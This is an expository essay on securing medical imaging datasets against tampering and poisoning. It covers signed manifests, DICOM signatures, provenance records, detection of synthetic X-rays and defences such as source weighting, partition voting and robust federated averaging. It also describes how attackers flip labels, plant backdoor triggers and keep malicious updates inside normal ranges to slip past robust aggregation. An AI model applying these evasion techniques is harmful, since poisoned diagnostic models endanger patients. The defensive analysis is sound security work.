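A hospital that sends thousands of files can list each file's name and hash in a manifest and sign the list once. For 20,000 files, the hashes take up 640 kilobytes. If someone changes a pixel in one X-ray, its hash no longer matches the list, and if they edit the list to match, the hospital's signature is no longer valid. A manifest also exposes missing files. If the images were only signed individually, an attacker could delete 300 X-rays of collapsed lungs, and the remaining 19,700 valid signatures would not reveal the deletion.

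The manifest has to cover the labels too, because flipping labels is the simplest form of poisoning. Many datasets keep labels in a separate spreadsheet. If the manifest lists only the images, someone can change "pneumonia" to "healthy" in the spreadsheet and every image will still pass the manifest check.

Manifests also help tell dataset versions apart. *Navigating the unseen peril* notes that public datasets change after publication, which makes results hard to replicate, and advises developers of clinical AI to keep a copy of the version they used or at least record its date. A single hash of the manifest would identify the version exactly.

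The NSA guidance extends this to later changes. The supplier signs the original data, and whoever revises it signs the revision. A signed database only allows additions, so permanently resizing or cropping an image creates a new entry with a note of the change. Developers check the database's certificate when they access it for a training run, and they stop and audit the data if the check fails. The guidance also tells recipients to examine a dataset for false or malicious material before they accept it, and to sign it on arrival. That signature covers the data as it arrived, including any errors the examination missed.

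### Signatures inside a DICOM file

The DICOM standard has included digital signatures since 2001. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) explains that a device can sign all or parts of an image and store the signature in the file's header, along with the signer's certificate. Any system that receives the file can then check the signature. The current standard, DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026), includes a signature for the technician or physician who approves an image, so others can later verify that the pixels are the ones this person saw.

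In the CT-GAN experiment, the researchers intercepted scans on their way from the scanner, so a radiologist who approved one afterwards would have signed the altered version.

The standard still allows two old hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, for this signature. Researchers can make pairs of different files that have the same hash under either function. An attacker could prepare such a pair, get the harmless image signed and later substitute the other without invalidating the signature. However, the attacker has to construct both files in advance, so this doesn't help them alter an X-ray that someone else has already signed. The signature also uses RSA, which a large enough quantum computer could break, whereas the NSA guidance recommends quantum-resistant signatures.

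Signatures also expire, typically after a few years, because certificates lapse and computers get better at breaking old methods. A collection of rare cases can take more than a decade to build, so its earliest signatures can expire before it is complete. A hospital could sign every image again before the old signature expires, but Eichelberg and colleagues consider this impractical for large archives. It could also send each image's hash to a timestamping service, which adds the date and signs both. This proves that the image existed in its current form while the original signature was valid, but the timestamp's signature will eventually expire too.

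An attacker who can't forge a signature can delete it. If a hospital's archive contains both signed and unsigned images, an altered X-ray without a signature looks like any other unsigned one. Signatures therefore protect an archive only if it rejects unsigned images, which a hospital can't do while most of its scanners can't sign them.

In 2020 very few scanners could sign the images they captured. According to Eichelberg and colleagues, hospitals saw little reason to ask for signatures that their other devices didn't support, and manufacturers saw little reason to add a feature that hospitals weren't asking for. Imaging equipment from different manufacturers also lacked an accepted standard for renewing certificates automatically. Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding hacked DICOM images* quotes an expert who says that most of DICOM's security features can't be used because manufacturers haven't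 implemented them. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many hospital images carry a signature. The situation may have improved since 2020, but *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, a March 2026 press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), listed signatures at the moment of capture among the recommended solutions, which suggests that they are not yet routine.

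A small computer connected to an old scanner can sign each image before forwarding it to the archive. But it signs whatever it receives, so an attacker could still tamper with the connection between the two.

Watermarks are harder to remove than signatures, because software hides them in the pixels as faint noise. They have never been standardised, and they slightly degrade the image. Eichelberg and colleagues also warn that if only some of the training images carry watermarks, a model could learn to use them as a shortcut.

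### Records for other software and for people

FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records between computer systems, has a Provenance resource that can record how an image file relates to an earlier version. A signature inside the file doesn't show this. The resource has fields for the data it describes, the sources used to make that data, the activity, the time, and the people, organisations or devices responsible. For a de-identified X-ray, it could link the new image to the original and name the company whose software removed the patient's identity. It can also include a digital signature, but this is optional. Without one, the record's reliability depends on the people and systems that can edit it.

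Dataset documentation is meant for human readers. The TRIPOD+AI checklist, which Gibson and colleagues used to score the two Kaggle tables, asks authors to state, among other things,

- the source of the data and the dates of collection
- the type of clinic, and the number and location of the centres
- who was eligible to take part
- how the researchers defined and measured the outcome and the predictors
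- how they prepared the data and handled missing values.

Answers to these questions could have revealed that all the healthy patients in some COVID-19 collections were children. Documentation can also be false. Different papers, for example, gave conflicting origins for the stroke table. But a specific false answer is easier to catch than a vague one, because someone can ask a named hospital whether it took the scans in a given year, whereas a sceptic has nothing to check if the uploader says only that the source is confidential.

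### Twenty thousand X-rays and two manifests

Suppose a hospital exports 20,000 chest X-rays for a developer and signs a manifest listing each image's hash and label. Before the developer receives the files, a service company removes the patients' identifying information and shrinks the images.

When the files arrive, the company checks the hospital's signature and recalculates the hashes. They all match, so the company has exactly the files the hospital signed. The checks begin to fail once the company starts working on the files.

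| Check | After the company removes names | After it resizes the images |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the whole file | Fails | Fails |
| DICOM signature on header and pixels | Fails | Fails |
| DICOM signature on pixels only | Passes, unless the company blanked out printed text | Fails |
| Hospital's signature on the manifest | Passes, but the files no longer match the list | Passes, but the files no longer match the list |

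The hospital's manifest is still genuine, but it describes 20,000 files that the developer will never receive. The company therefore has to make a second manifest that lists the hash of each original, the hash of its new version, the label, and the software and settings used. The company must sign this one itself, because the hospital hasn't seen the new files and can't vouch for them.

The developer now has two valid signatures but must still trust the company's claim that each new image came from the original listed beside it. A dishonest employee could replace an X-ray with a different one and list the original's hash beside the replacement, and both signatures would still be valid.

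The hospital can close this gap because it still has the originals. It can run the same software on them and compare the results with the company's images. If someone swapped 250 of the 20,000 images, a random sample of 200 would include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − (1 − 250/20,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

If they swapped only 20, the probability would fall to 18%. But the comparison is automated, so the hospital could check all 20,000, provided that the software produces the same output every time and the company discloses its settings. The hospital could also remove the names and resize the images itself, and sign only the finished files.

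How much the signed records reveal depends on what went wrong and when.

| Problem | Do the signed records expose it? |
|---|---|
| Someone swaps a file | Yes, if it happens after a signature and before the next check. No, if it happens before the hospital signs. If it happens inside the company before it signs, only a comparison with the originals reveals it |
| Someone enters a wrong label before the hospital signs | No |
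| Someone at the hospital fabricates a patient | No |
| The export includes a copy from a public collection | Only if the file is unaltered and someone compares its hash with the public one |

Provenance records make a fabricated patient easier to investigate. They point to a hospital, which can look for a doctor's order, an appointment, a bill and an entry in the scanner's log. Faking all of these takes more access than adding one image to an export. Signatures made by the scanner would make forgery harder still, because the forger would need a real scanner to sign the image, although they could still scan a healthy colleague under an invented name.

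The copy from a public collection could get in by accident, for example if a doctor had saved it in the archive for teaching. After the company resizes it, its hash no longer matches the public file's, so the developer would need the approximate matching that the NSA guidance recommends for near-duplicates. A match still wouldn't show which file is the copy, because the public collection might have obtained the X-ray from this hospital. The dates in the two provenance records could show which file came first.

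Every signature can be valid in all four cases. A signature proves who vouched for the data but doesn't prove that the data is true. The NSA guidance includes a similar warning about content credentials, which are signed notes on a media file's origin and edits. A signature is useful mostly for accountability. If a label is wrong, the developer knows whom to ask, and the hospital can't easily deny having supplied it.

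Even a signature made when a photograph is taken doesn't guarantee that the photograph is accurate. *Navigating the unseen peril* mentions owners of Samsung phones who complained that the camera's AI replaced their photographs of the moon with a stock image and gave their babies teeth. If a phone altered a photograph of a mole in this way and then signed it, the signature would still be valid. The review recommends that people take medical photographs with an app that uses no filters.

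### Removing the name without losing the patient

Removing the patient's identity makes a doubtful label harder to investigate, and doing so is complicated. Eichelberg and colleagues counted more than 4,500 possible header fields in the 2020 version of DICOM. The standard's de-identification instructions cover about 350 of them, and manufacturers can add private fields. Software can follow these instructions strictly or keep certain details, such as which device took the image. These details help a developer look for shortcuts, but each one also makes the patient easier to identify.

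As a compromise, DICOM lets software encrypt the values it removes and store them in the header of the de-identified image. If only the hospital has the key, a developer can send back a doubtful X-ray and the hospital can find the patient. But every copy of the file contains the patient's encrypted identity, so a thief who obtains the key could identify everyone at once. A hospital can avoid this risk by using random codes instead, as long as it keeps the list of codes safe.

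A hospital that replaces each patient number with its hash may still expose the numbers, even though nobody can run a hash backwards. If the numbers have eight digits, there are only 100 million of them, so a computer that tries 10 million a second can hash them all in ten seconds and find the match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this.

The original X-rays are much harder to guess from their hashes in the company's manifest, because an image file has far more possible contents than an eight-digit number. But anyone who already has the original file, perhaps from a data breach, could confirm that it is in the dataset and look up the label. The company could reduce this risk by showing those hashes only to an auditor.

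### Copies that leave their records behind

When someone re-uploads a DICOM image as a PNG, any signature and encrypted identity disappear with the header. The uploader could sign the new file, but that signature would only prove who uploaded it. A good record for a merged dataset would list the manifest of each part, because a single signature on the merged files would make the person who combined them look like the source.

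Some large datasets contain only links to images on other people's websites. If the domain name of one of those websites expires, anyone can buy it and replace the images, an attack called split-view poisoning. The NSA guidance reports that an attacker can often buy control of enough of such a dataset to poison it for about $1,000, and in one case for as little as $60. Its examples are general collections of web images, but a medical dataset that linked to teaching websites would have the same weakness.

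Hashes solve this problem well. The person who compiles the list publishes a hash for every image, and anyone who downloads the images discards those that don't match. Some of the discarded images will be harmless, because a website may have recompressed its pictures. The method also requires a list, so it can't protect images that software collects from the web without one.

Users of a pretrained model don't see the data it was trained on. The NSA guidance advises buyers to ask developers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. A developer who had never checked could honestly sign that statement, so the buyer should also ask what checks the developer made.

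### Can radiologists recognise a generated scan?

Missing records would matter less if experts could recognise a fabricated image by sight. Several recent studies have tested whether they can. In one, described in an RSNA press release, 17 radiologists from six countries rated the quality of a set of X-rays without knowing that ChatGPT had generated half of them. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, only seven mentioned AI-generated images.

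The researchers then told the radiologists that some images were synthetic and asked them to separate those from the real ones. They were right 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. On chest X-rays from RoentGen, a model built to generate them, the average was 70%, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. Years of experience made no difference. The synthetic images often looked too perfect, with very smooth bones and unusually symmetrical lungs.

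Images from newer generators are harder to detect, especially when the generator starts from a real X-ray. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used models from OpenAI and Google to generate X-rays that matched findings from real radiology reports. For half of the synthetic images, the models added the disease to a normal X-ray from a real patient of the same sex and similar age. Four radiologists then judged 1,280 synthetic and 320 real images one at a time.

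They recognised 45.0% of the synthetic images and correctly accepted 92.4% of the real ones. They caught 56.1% of the images the model had generated from scratch, but only 34.0% of those it had made by editing a real X-ray. The 45.0% isn't directly comparable with the 75% in the ChatGPT study, which counts correct answers on both real and synthetic images. Averaging Wang and colleagues' rates for synthetic and real images gives 68.7%, so the two studies differ less than they first appear to.

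The radiologists did much better when they saw an edited X-ray they had missed next to a real X-ray of the same disease. They then picked out the edited one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer checking a training set wouldn't have such pairs.

Results for other types of scan vary widely. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes a study by Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams, in which 182 radiologists looked at 20 generated and 10 real images. They recognised 91% of the generated X-rays, 77% of the MRI scans and 70% of the CT scans. With so few images, these differences are uncertain, and 76% of the readers misjudged one head CT. The high figure for X-rays probably reflects the generator, an adapted version of Stable Diffusion, more than X-rays in general. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image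 translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists sorted an equal mix of real and synthetic MRI images and were right 49% and 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

Screening a real dataset is harder still because most of the images will be genuine. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 X-rays are synthetic, and a radiologist performs as well as those in Wang and colleagues' study. She catches 90 of the synthetic images and misses 110, but she also flags 7.6% of the 19,800 real ones, or about 1,505. Only one in 18 flagged images is synthetic. To check them, the developer would have to ask the hospital for the original scans, which only works if someone recorded where each image came from.

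These numbers are rough. Synthetic images made up 80% of Wang and colleagues' set, which may have affected judgement, and the radiologists saw cropped pictures without the original DICOM files. A forger would also have to produce a believable header, although copying one from a genuine scan may be easy.

Software can also look for generated images, but its success may depend on which model made them. In the ChatGPT study, GPT-4o was 85% accurate at recognising images it had made, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 56% accurate. Both models and the image generator have since been superseded. Wang and colleagues conclude that looking at an image is unlikely to be enough to establish where it came from. Images with a complete provenance record still need to be examined, because a hospital can sign a fabricated scan.

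### What a blockchain adds to a signed log

Researchers often suggest blockchains for medical data, and the best way to judge them is against an ordinary signed log. In such a log, each entry includes the hash of the one before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁).

Changing an entry in the log changes its hash and every hash after it, so anyone who has kept a copy of the latest hash will notice. If nobody outside has a copy, though, the log's owner can rewrite everything from that entry onwards and sign it again.

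A blockchain is a chain of this kind that many participants store, with a common rule for adding entries. No single participant can rewrite it without the others noticing, and it doesn't depend on one organisation to run it. Eichelberg and colleagues therefore see it as a way to prove, without a trusted timestamping service, when an image existed. This could be useful to fifty hospitals and companies that don't trust each other, but they could get most of the same protection if one of them ran a signed log and sent the latest hash to the other 49 every night.

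A blockchain can verify that an image hasn't changed since someone registered it. If a clinic adds an adversarial perturbation before registering an image, the blockchain will preserve the altered version. It will preserve a wrong label or an invented patient's record in the same way. *Securing AI-based Healthcare Systems using Blockchain Technology* (Shinde, Patil and colleagues, 2022) makes the much broader claim that blockchains can verify medical data and protect healthcare AI against adversarial attacks, although it acknowledges that the research is at an early stage.

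Permanent storage is also a problem because hospitals sometimes have to delete a patient's data. Even the NSA guidance, which recommends databases that only allow additions, says that some old material may have to be removed. Participants should therefore put only hashes on a blockchain and keep the images elsewhere. A blockchain used this way does little more than a signed log with outside witnesses.

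### The cost to small hospitals

Hashing the images takes little computing time. If an X-ray takes up 15 megabytes, a computer that processes 500 megabytes a second can hash 20,000 of them, or 300 gigabytes, in ten minutes. The main expenses are scanners that can sign images, staff who manage keys and certificates, and people who respond when a developer questions an image. Digital Health Insights calls secure DICOM complex and expensive, but gives no cost figures for hospitals.

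Developers who accepted only data with a full set of signatures would probably end up buying from large, wealthy hospitals. They would lose some of the variety in patients and scanners that led them to look for more sources. A regional network or the company that runs a hospital's PACS could sign for the hospital, but the signature would then identify the signer, and the developer would depend on the signer's logs to know which hospital took the scan.

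A small hospital doesn't need a certificate or a new scanner to let a developer check its files. It can make a manifest with free software, calculate a single hash of the manifest, and have someone read the hash's 64 characters to the developer over the phone. If the developer called a number they already knew to be the hospital's, and the hash matches, they can check all 20,000 files against the manifest.

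## Using the origin of data to find and limit poisoning

In the earlier example, fifty hospitals each supply 20,000 images, here chest X-rays, and 250 of one hospital's images are poisoned. Signed manifests reliably show the developer where every image came from, but the developer has no reason yet to suspect one hospital more than another.

### What an audit can find

The developer pays a radiologist to check 1,000 images. If she recognises every poisoned image she sees, her chance of finding at least one depends on how the developer picks the 1,000.

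| Images checked | Chance of finding a poisoned one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 at random from the pool | 22% |
| 20 from each hospital | 22% |
| 1,000 from one hospital, picked by guesswork | 2% |
| 1,000 from the guilty hospital | Over 99.99% |

The first two figures are

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22.1%

1 − (1 − 250/20,000)²⁰ ≈ 22.2%.

Checking the same number of images from each hospital is therefore almost no better than checking a random sample. For a 95% chance, the radiologist would have to check about 12,000 images either way. Source labels help an audit only when there is a reason to suspect a particular hospital, such as a complaint about missed cancers or an odd result from one of the tests described below.

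Assuming that she recognises poisoned images is optimistic. If she recognises only one in ten, her chance falls to 2.5% with a random sample and to 71% at the hospital that supplied them. If the attacker used a faint trigger and left the labels correct, she may recognise none, in which case checking more images will not help.

The developer can also group the images by the technician or company that handled them. If the attacker is a technician who handled only 2,000 of the hospital's images, one in eight images in that group is poisoned, and checking 20 of them gives a 93% chance of finding at least one. An attacker at a company that processes files for all fifty hospitals could poison five images from each. No hospital would stand out, but all 250 images would have the company's name in their provenance records.

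### Training with and without each source

*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposes a test that can help identify a source of poisoned data. The developer trains one model on all the data and another on everything except one source, then compares their accuracy on a small set of trusted examples. If the second model is more accurate, the developer removes that source. For a million examples from fifty hospitals, testing every hospital takes about fifty extra training runs, whereas an earlier method that tests each example separately would take a million.

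A developer with no trusted examples can hold back part of the untrusted data for evaluation, but must then exclude the suspect source from the evaluation as well as the training. Otherwise, its false labels can make the poisoned data appear to improve the model. Baracaldo and colleagues showed this with 200 genuine data points and 30 poisoned ones. Removing the poison from the training data alone produced a better model, but its measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the evaluation data still contained false labels. When those were removed too, measured accuracy rose to 93%. The developer needs records of each point's source to know which evaluation points to remove.

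They also simulated a group of devices, some under an attacker's control, that each supplied 50 data points for a task with two classes.

| Devices the attacker controls | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, source-removal test | Accuracy, perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 92.6% |

The test helped a lot against the larger attacks but did slightly more harm than good against the smallest, likely in part because it removed honest devices. If a source makes no real difference to accuracy, the model trained without it will still score higher about half the time by chance. A developer who removed every source whose absence raised the score could therefore lose many of the 49 honest hospitals. Repeating each training run would show how much accuracy varies by chance but would multiply the computation needed.

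In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, the test worked nearly as well as a perfect filter once 150 trusted images were available. But the training set had only 120 images, so the developer could have trained on the trusted images instead.

All these attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy, and the attacker's devices sent only poisoned data. By contrast, 98.75% of the data from the hospital that supplied the poisoned cases is genuine, and a backdoor barely changes accuracy on ordinary images, so the models trained with and without that hospital would probably score about the same. The test is more likely to detect an attack on one group of patients, provided that the developer compares sensitivity in each group. That comparison requires enough trusted cases, because with only 20 cancers from the group, missing one changes the sensitivity by five percentage points.

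### Giving each source a weight

Removing the guilty hospital also discards 19,750 good X-rays. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, keep every source but give some less influence. For each source *i*, they estimate a distance *d*ᵢ from a small trusted dataset. This is the largest gap that any model of the chosen type could have between its error rate on the source and its error rate on the trusted data. They then choose the weights *α*ᵢ that minimise

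Σ *α*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + *λ* √(Σ *α*ᵢ²/*m*ᵢ),

where *m*ᵢ is the number of examples from source *i*. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted data, and the second favours spreading the weight over as much data as possible. The number *λ* sets the balance between them, and the developer chooses it by testing on the trusted data.

If two hospitals have 10,000 images each and distances of 0.02 and 0.10, the more distant one gets 47% of the weight when *λ* = 100, which is nearly an equal share. It gets 16% when *λ* = 10 and none when *λ* is below 8.

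Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method on animal photographs, which they divided into one trusted group and 59 sources of 500 images each. They tried six kinds of corruption, such as shuffling labels or blurring images, on 85 classification tasks, for a total of 510 combinations. With 50 of the 59 sources corrupt, weighting did significantly better than training on everything in 468 combinations and about equally well in the other 42. It also did better than training on the trusted group alone in 442. The method can work when most sources are corrupt because it compares each source with trusted data instead of with the other sources.

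But these corruptions affected whole sources. Changing 250 of a hospital's 20,000 images can alter any model's error rate on that hospital's data by at most 1.25 percentage points, so the hospital's distance can rise by at most 0.0125. With 500 trusted images, the measured error rate of a model that is wrong 10% of the time typically varies by 1.3 points by chance. The hospital with the altered images would therefore keep roughly its normal weight.

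Each hospital can also compute the distance itself using a copy of the trusted data, without moving its patients' images. A dishonest hospital could then report a false distance, so Konstantinov and Lampert suggest secure hardware that checks the calculation.

### A guarantee when most sources are honest

Mathematicians have long known that if an attacker can corrupt a fixed share of a single dataset, no learning method can guarantee a model close to the best possible, however large the dataset. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, proved that the situation is better when the data comes in separate batches and the attacker can corrupt only some of them. Their guarantee has four main conditions:

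- fewer than half of the sources are corrupt
- all honest sources draw their examples independently from the same population
- the learning method uses the information about which example came from which source
- the type of model is simple enough that, with sufficient data, its measured error approaches its true error.

Their method needs no trusted data. It measures the distance between every pair of sources, keeps those that are close to at least half of the others, and trains on what remains. Because honest sources are in the majority, any source that passes must be close to at least one of them. Apart from constants and logarithms, the model's error exceeds the best possible by at most

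1/√(*km*) + *α*/√*m*,

where *k* is the number of honest sources, *m* the number of examples from each, and *α* the share of corrupt sources. With seven corrupt hospitals out of fifty and 20,000 images from each, this comes to about 0.002. The corresponding figure for an honest hospital that trains alone is 1/√*m*, or 0.007. These numbers are not actual error rates, but they show why an honest hospital can gain from sharing data even if some of its partners are malicious.

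The paper also proves that the guarantee no longer holds if the developer merges all the sources and ignores where each example came from. If the share of corrupt hospitals stays the same, adding more hospitals isn't enough to restore accuracy unless each one also supplies more data.

The theorem is more useful as a reason to keep source labels than as a tool for building an X-ray model. A large neural network can memorise its training images, so some version of it could classify every image from one hospital correctly and every image from another incorrectly. All pairs of hospitals would then appear equally far apart. The theorem also covers only the average error on ordinary patients, which a backdoor hardly affects.

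### Letting groups of hospitals vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi divide the training data into separate groups, train a model on each group and let the models vote. A poisoned image can affect only the model trained on its group. This limit holds even if nobody recognises the image as poisoned or knows how the attack works.

They assign each image to a group by its hash, which scatters the images from any one source across the groups. If a developer did this with 50 groups, the 250 poisoned X-rays would end up in practically all of them and could corrupt every vote. To withstand many poisoned images, this version needs many small groups, and models trained on small groups are weaker. On handwritten digits, it could guarantee that at least half of the test answers would stay the same despite more than 500 inserted images. On small colour photographs, it could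 guarantee this for only nine inserted images.

If the source labels are reliable, the developer can put each hospital's images in a separate group. The hospital that supplies poisoned images then controls only one vote out of fifty, whether it poisons 250 images or all 20,000.

Suppose that 33 models classify an X-ray as diseased and 17 as healthy. Each corrupt hospital can switch one vote, so seven could narrow the result to 26 against 24, eight could produce a tie, and nine could reverse it. If the developer is right that no more than seven hospitals are corrupt, this X-ray gets the same answer as it would with fifty honest ones. That answer may still be wrong, because models trained on honest data also make mistakes.

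Voting also protects against backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this works only if the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data. A pattern that looks like a real tumour could mislead all fifty models without any poisoning. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection if the individual models learn as much as possible from their data, but this rests on an unproven conjecture.

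The drawback is that each model is trained on only 20,000 images instead of a million. If a condition shows on one X-ray in 10,000, each hospital has about two examples and none of the fifty models is likely to learn it, so the developer loses much of the benefit of pooling data. A compromise is to form ten groups of five hospitals, with about ten examples in each group, but a vote of 7 to 3 can then withstand only one corrupt group.

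One incidental advantage of separate models is that none can learn its own hospital's marker as a shortcut. They may still do badly on X-rays from elsewhere.

### Federated learning and robust averaging

In federated learning, the coordinator knows which hospital sent an update but can't see the images used to produce it. A dishonest hospital can train on poisoned images and send the resulting update, or it can alter the weights directly. Because the basic method averages all the updates, a hospital can outweigh the others by sending a very large update.

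Suppose five hospitals of equal size propose changes to one weight of the model. Four are honest and send 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, and the fifth is an attacker and sends −2.00. The average is −0.32, so the weight moves the wrong way. Robust averaging replaces the ordinary average with a rule that limits the effect of extreme values. The median of the five numbers is 0.10. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, also gives 0.10.

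Other rules compare the hospitals' whole updates instead of one weight at a time. Krum picks the update closest to its nearest neighbours, and Multi-Krum averages several such updates. Clipping shortens updates that are too far from the rest instead of discarding them.

*Suppressing Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Medical Imaging* (Alkhunaizi, Kamzolov and colleagues, 2022) compared several rules on 191,456 chest X-rays divided equally among ten simulated hospitals. The paper's own rule gives less weight to updates that are unusually far from the others. The table shows the AUC averaged over all rounds of training.

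| Rule | No attack | One hospital flips labels | Four send noise | Four send noise or enlarged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Krum | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Their rule | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

With four noisy hospitals, ordinary averaging performed no better than chance, while the best rules lost almost no performance. On skin images, where the mix of images differed between hospitals, the new rule worked with up to half of the hospitals corrupt and failed at 60%.

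These are mostly crude attacks that a coordinator would notice because the model stops working. Flipping labels at one hospital hardly changed the AUC under any rule, but Alkhunaizi and colleagues note that it reduces accuracy on the class the attacker targets. An attacker who wants the model to miss one disease would prefer that result.

Backdoors are harder to stop. *Secure yet fragile*, a study of federated models for medical images, reports that attack success rates under ordinary averaging reached 99.93% on one set of tissue images and 100% on another. Robust averaging has had mixed results in experiments on non-medical images. In *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025), most rules stopped backdoors on simple pictures of digits and clothes. But *BackFed* (2025) found that the median and trimmed mean could not effectively stop attackers who took part repeatedly, and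 that no robust averaging rule reliably stopped attacks with specially optimised triggers.

A medical project with six hospitals generally uses all of them in every training round, while a service with a million phones may pick only a few each time. Backdoors fade mainly because the attacker is absent from later rounds, but a dishonest hospital can renew its backdoor in each one.

An attacker can also keep its updates within the normal range. In the example with five hospitals, an attacker that sends 0.13 instead of −2.00 moves the median from 0.10 to 0.11. This change is tiny, but the attacker can make similar changes to millions of weights in every round.

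Small projects also have too few hospitals for some rules. In the preprint *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested eight rules on three medical datasets with four or six hospitals or regions each. Krum needs at least five participants to tolerate one attacker, and a related rule, Bulyan, needs seven. Only one of the datasets, the ISIC skin images from six centres, contains images. When one centre attacked, accuracy fell by a mean of 9.4 percentage points with ordinary averaging that counted all centres equally, and by 2.2 to 5.5 points with the robust rules.

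Giving larger hospitals more weight can undo this protection. One of the six skin centres holds 53.4% of the training images. If the median weights each centre by its number of images, that centre's value is always the median, and the other five have no influence. When that centre attacked, accuracy fell to about 12%, close to guessing. A dishonest hospital might gain the same control by exaggerating its image count. Malkani assumes that hospitals report these counts honestly, and recommends applying size weights only after a rule has chosen which updates to keep.

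### Searching for odd images and disagreeing models

A developer who holds the images can look for the poisoned ones directly. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) use the numbers that a trained network computes for each image before it answers. The network classifies most images labelled "healthy" that way because the lungs look healthy, but it classifies the poisoned ones that way because of the trigger, so the two kinds may form separate clusters.

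A similar method, spectral signatures, looks for the direction in which these numbers vary most and flags the images that lie furthest along it. If a share *ε* of the images is poisoned and the trigger shifts their numbers by a distance *δ*, the shift adds

*ε*(1 − *ε*)*δ*²

to the variance in that direction. Suppose half of all the X-rays are labelled "healthy", including the 250 poisoned ones. In the whole pool, 250 of 500,000 is so small a share that the shift must be about 45 times the ordinary standard deviation to double the variance. Among the guilty hospital's 10,000 "healthy" images, a shift of about six standard deviations is enough. Running the method on each hospital separately therefore makes a weaker trigger visible.

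Even an unreliable detector can help an audit identify the hospital that supplied poisoned images. For example, a detector might catch half of the poisoned images and wrongly flag one genuine image in 1,000. It would flag about 20 images at each honest hospital and 145 at the source of the poisoned images. Only 11% of the flagged images across the whole pool would be poisoned, compared with 86% at that hospital. The developer could remove the flagged images there and keep the rest of the hospital's data.

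This kind of detector can find backdoors that accuracy tests miss, but it needs the images, so a federated coordinator can't use it in this form. It also works only if the trigger leaves a distinct trace in the model, and an attacker who knows about the method may choose a trigger that resembles ordinary variation between patients.

Abtahi and colleagues propose monitoring deployed models for disagreement. For an X-ray product, they would run the current version alongside the two previous ones and models from other vendors. Radiologists would review cases in which the current version disagrees with the older ones about particular groups of patients. In federated learning, staff would track which hospital's local model disagrees most with the others. Abtahi and colleagues say none of these arrangements has been validated, and they have not assessed the cost or whether the arrangements would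 work in a clinic.

Comparing a model with older versions or other vendors' models could plausibly reveal poisoning if the poison arrived recently and the other models don't share it. Old versions trained on the same poisoned archive, or vendors' models built from the same pretrained model, could give the same wrong answer. Unpoisoned models also disagree often. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of patients. A radiologist could not investigate all of those cases, so the hospital would have to look for patterns, such as a new version that suddenly finds fewer cancers in one group. A backdoor with an artificial trigger would cause no disagreement until someone used the trigger.

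### The honest hospital that looks suspicious

Most of these methods treat an unusual source as suspect, but a hospital can be unusual because of its patients. If one of the fifty hospitals were a children's hospital, removing its X-rays might slightly improve accuracy on a trusted set of adult X-rays, so the source-removal test would reject it. Source weighting would reduce its influence, and the 2020 theorem wouldn't apply because the hospital's patients come from a different population. In a vote, the 49 models trained on adults could outvote the only one trained on children.

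The measured loss of accuracy can be large. Malkani ran the averaging rules on the skin images with all six centres honest, so any loss came from the defence. The scores are averages over the types of skin lesion.

| Rule, all centres counted equally | Overall accuracy | Accuracy at the worst-served centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 49.6% | 43.8% |
| Clipping | 49.4% | 43.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 48.0% | 36.8% |
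| Median | 44.3% | 37.1% |
| Krum | 23.2% | 17.7% |

Multi-Krum had little effect on overall accuracy, but it gave one honest centre no influence, and accuracy at the worst-served centre fell by seven points. Leaving a hospital out of training lowered accuracy on its own patients by up to 42 points in the skin data and up to 34 in a heart disease dataset.

Malkani found that the median and similar rules discounted whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates, whether it was large or small. In the heart data, it was the smallest, a Swiss hospital with 30 patients in the training set. In the skin data, the median gave the largest centre about half of its equal share of influence and raised the influence of the smallest. The study used simple models on fixed image features, so these effects could be larger or smaller in a fully trained network. None of the three datasets was chosen to represent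 rare diseases, and the harm to patients with these diseases remains largely unmeasured.

One reply is that a developer should judge each source by the patients the product is meant to help. If the product is only for adults, it is reasonable to give less weight to images from a children's hospital. If it is for everyone, the trusted set also needs images of children, and the developer should compare results for children and adults separately. This works only if somebody can verify enough images of the rarer group, and verified images of that group are the hardest to get.

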